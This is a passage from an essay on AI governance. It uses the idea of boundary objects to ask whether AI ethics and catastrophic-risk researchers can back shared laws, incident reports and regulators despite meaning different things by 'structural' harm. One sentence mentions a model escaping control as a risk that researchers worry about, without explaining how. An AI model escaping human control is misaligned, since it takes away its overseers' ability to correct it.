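Their main example is a zoology museum at Berkeley, California. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a fortune, founded it in 1908 and chose Joseph Grinnell as director. Grinnell wanted to know how the environment affects evolution and where species live. Amateur collectors wanted to go camping and preserve California's wildlife, and trappers wanted money for their animals. California became a boundary object for them. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but divided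 the state into "life zones", areas that support different plants and animals.

Grinnell also gave collectors a standard form and strict instructions for labels and field notes, so a collector who had no interest in evolution could still bring back something Grinnell could use. Star and Griesemer explain that this works by emphasising "how, and not what or why". Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements similarly let people support a measure for different reasons. Star and Griesemer recognise that groups don't always cooperate this willingly, and name coercion and silencing as other ways to deal with conflicting aims.

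The vagueness of "structural" would be an advantage if it let people with different concerns support the same law. For example, a union lawyer concerned mainly with warehouse workers and a catastrophic-risk researcher concerned mainly with a model escaping control could both support a law that makes companies record why they overrode a safety warning. If they had to agree on a definition of structural harm first, they might never get as far as discussing the law.

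On the other hand, people can mistake a shared word for a shared aim. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, call a term a "counterfeit boundary object" when groups cooperate because each wrongly believes that the other reads it the same way. They discuss words such as "trust" and "memory" in rules for AI agents, but the danger is more general. Two people who both say "structural" may not notice that they mean different things until they have to spend money, whereas a collector could see at once that a biologist's map differed from his own.

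Other shared terms have hidden differences like this. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023) cites sustainability research in which "resilience" failed to coordinate different communities because their understandings of it differed in important ways. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that many safety researchers would accept defining their field as any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but often treat some of that work as marginal or as not safety research at all. Similarly, both groups might vote for a fund for "structural" research, and the trustees might then spend everything on agreements between laboratories and nothing on the rejected applicants.

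A word alone probably should not count as a boundary object. Star (2010) complained in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* that much later research had concentrated on flexible interpretation, only one of the idea's three parts. The other two are how people organise their work and how they move between a loose shared version of the object and their own more precise ones.

*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) repeats Star's concern and applies the idea to a more definite case, regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The boundary objects there are a particular system and the law that applies to it.

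The two groups could use a standard AI incident report in a similar way. It might record who approved the release, what rivals were doing at the time, who had given a warning, who lost out, and whether those people could complain. Catastrophic-risk researchers could search the reports for pressure from competitors, and AI ethics researchers could look for the people who repeatedly lost out. Neither group would need to accept the other's theory. According to Star and Griesemer, Grinnell wanted his collectors to record even details that looked unimportant, because nobody could anticipate what later researchers would need.

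### Concentrated power

The best argument that the two concerns are one is that both depend on enforcement. In the illustration, the agreement to be careful and the charge for damage both require a regulator who can overrule the laboratories. The agreement needs one because a laboratory that secretly rushes earns 4 instead of 3. If the laboratories become powerful enough to defeat the charge, they can probably weaken the agreement too. Similarly, a company that can safely ignore rejected job applicants may be able to ignore its own safety testers, because nobody can make it listen to either group. A stronger regulator would then help with both problems, whichever one led people to create it.

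Catastrophic-risk researchers have made large parts of this argument themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that if only a few people control AI, the result could be "the most severe economic and power inequality in human history". It notes that corporations have long lobbied to weaken laws that restrict them, and says AI could let them "entirely drown out the voices of citizens". It also warns that advanced AI could make the moral defects of today's societies permanent, a concern that someone who studies racism in policing would have good reason to share.

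Even Deepak P. acknowledges that Britain's AI Safety Institute warned that AI could "concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". Deepak P. objects that the practical proposals did hardly anything about this danger. That is a serious charge against the institute, but it doesn't dispute the warning.

The *Overview* classifies concentrated power as "top-down" misuse rather than "structural" risk, so anyone who searched only for the word "structural" would miss some of the closest agreement between the groups.

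The groups also have to prove different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power "does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment" by itself. Someone who predicts either must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why nobody manages to correct it. An AI ethics researcher has less to prove, because an applicant who cannot challenge an unfair decision has already been harmed.

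People who share a worry about how the powerful use AI can still disagree about the danger from AI itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the reasoning of optimists and pessimists about AI risk. Eight optimistic speakers argued that the danger comes from what people do with AI, not from AI acting on its own. Seven pessimistic speakers argued that concentrated control of AI would make authoritarian rule easier. Both sides worried about human actors, but they disagreed about whether this worry should replace the fear of autonomous AI or add to it. Whittaker and Bengio seem to differ in much the same way, although they signed the same declaration.

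A merger between the two imaginary laboratories would strain the agreement. With no rival, the merged company would choose to be careful even without a regulator, and it would earn all 6. Someone who worries mainly about races might welcome that. The outsiders would still lose 5, and they would now face a single opponent with all the money. AI ethics researchers would probably oppose the merger, as would catastrophic-risk researchers who fear that concentrated power could become irreversible. Catastrophic-risk researchers might disagree with each other about the merger as much as they disagree with AI ethics researchers.
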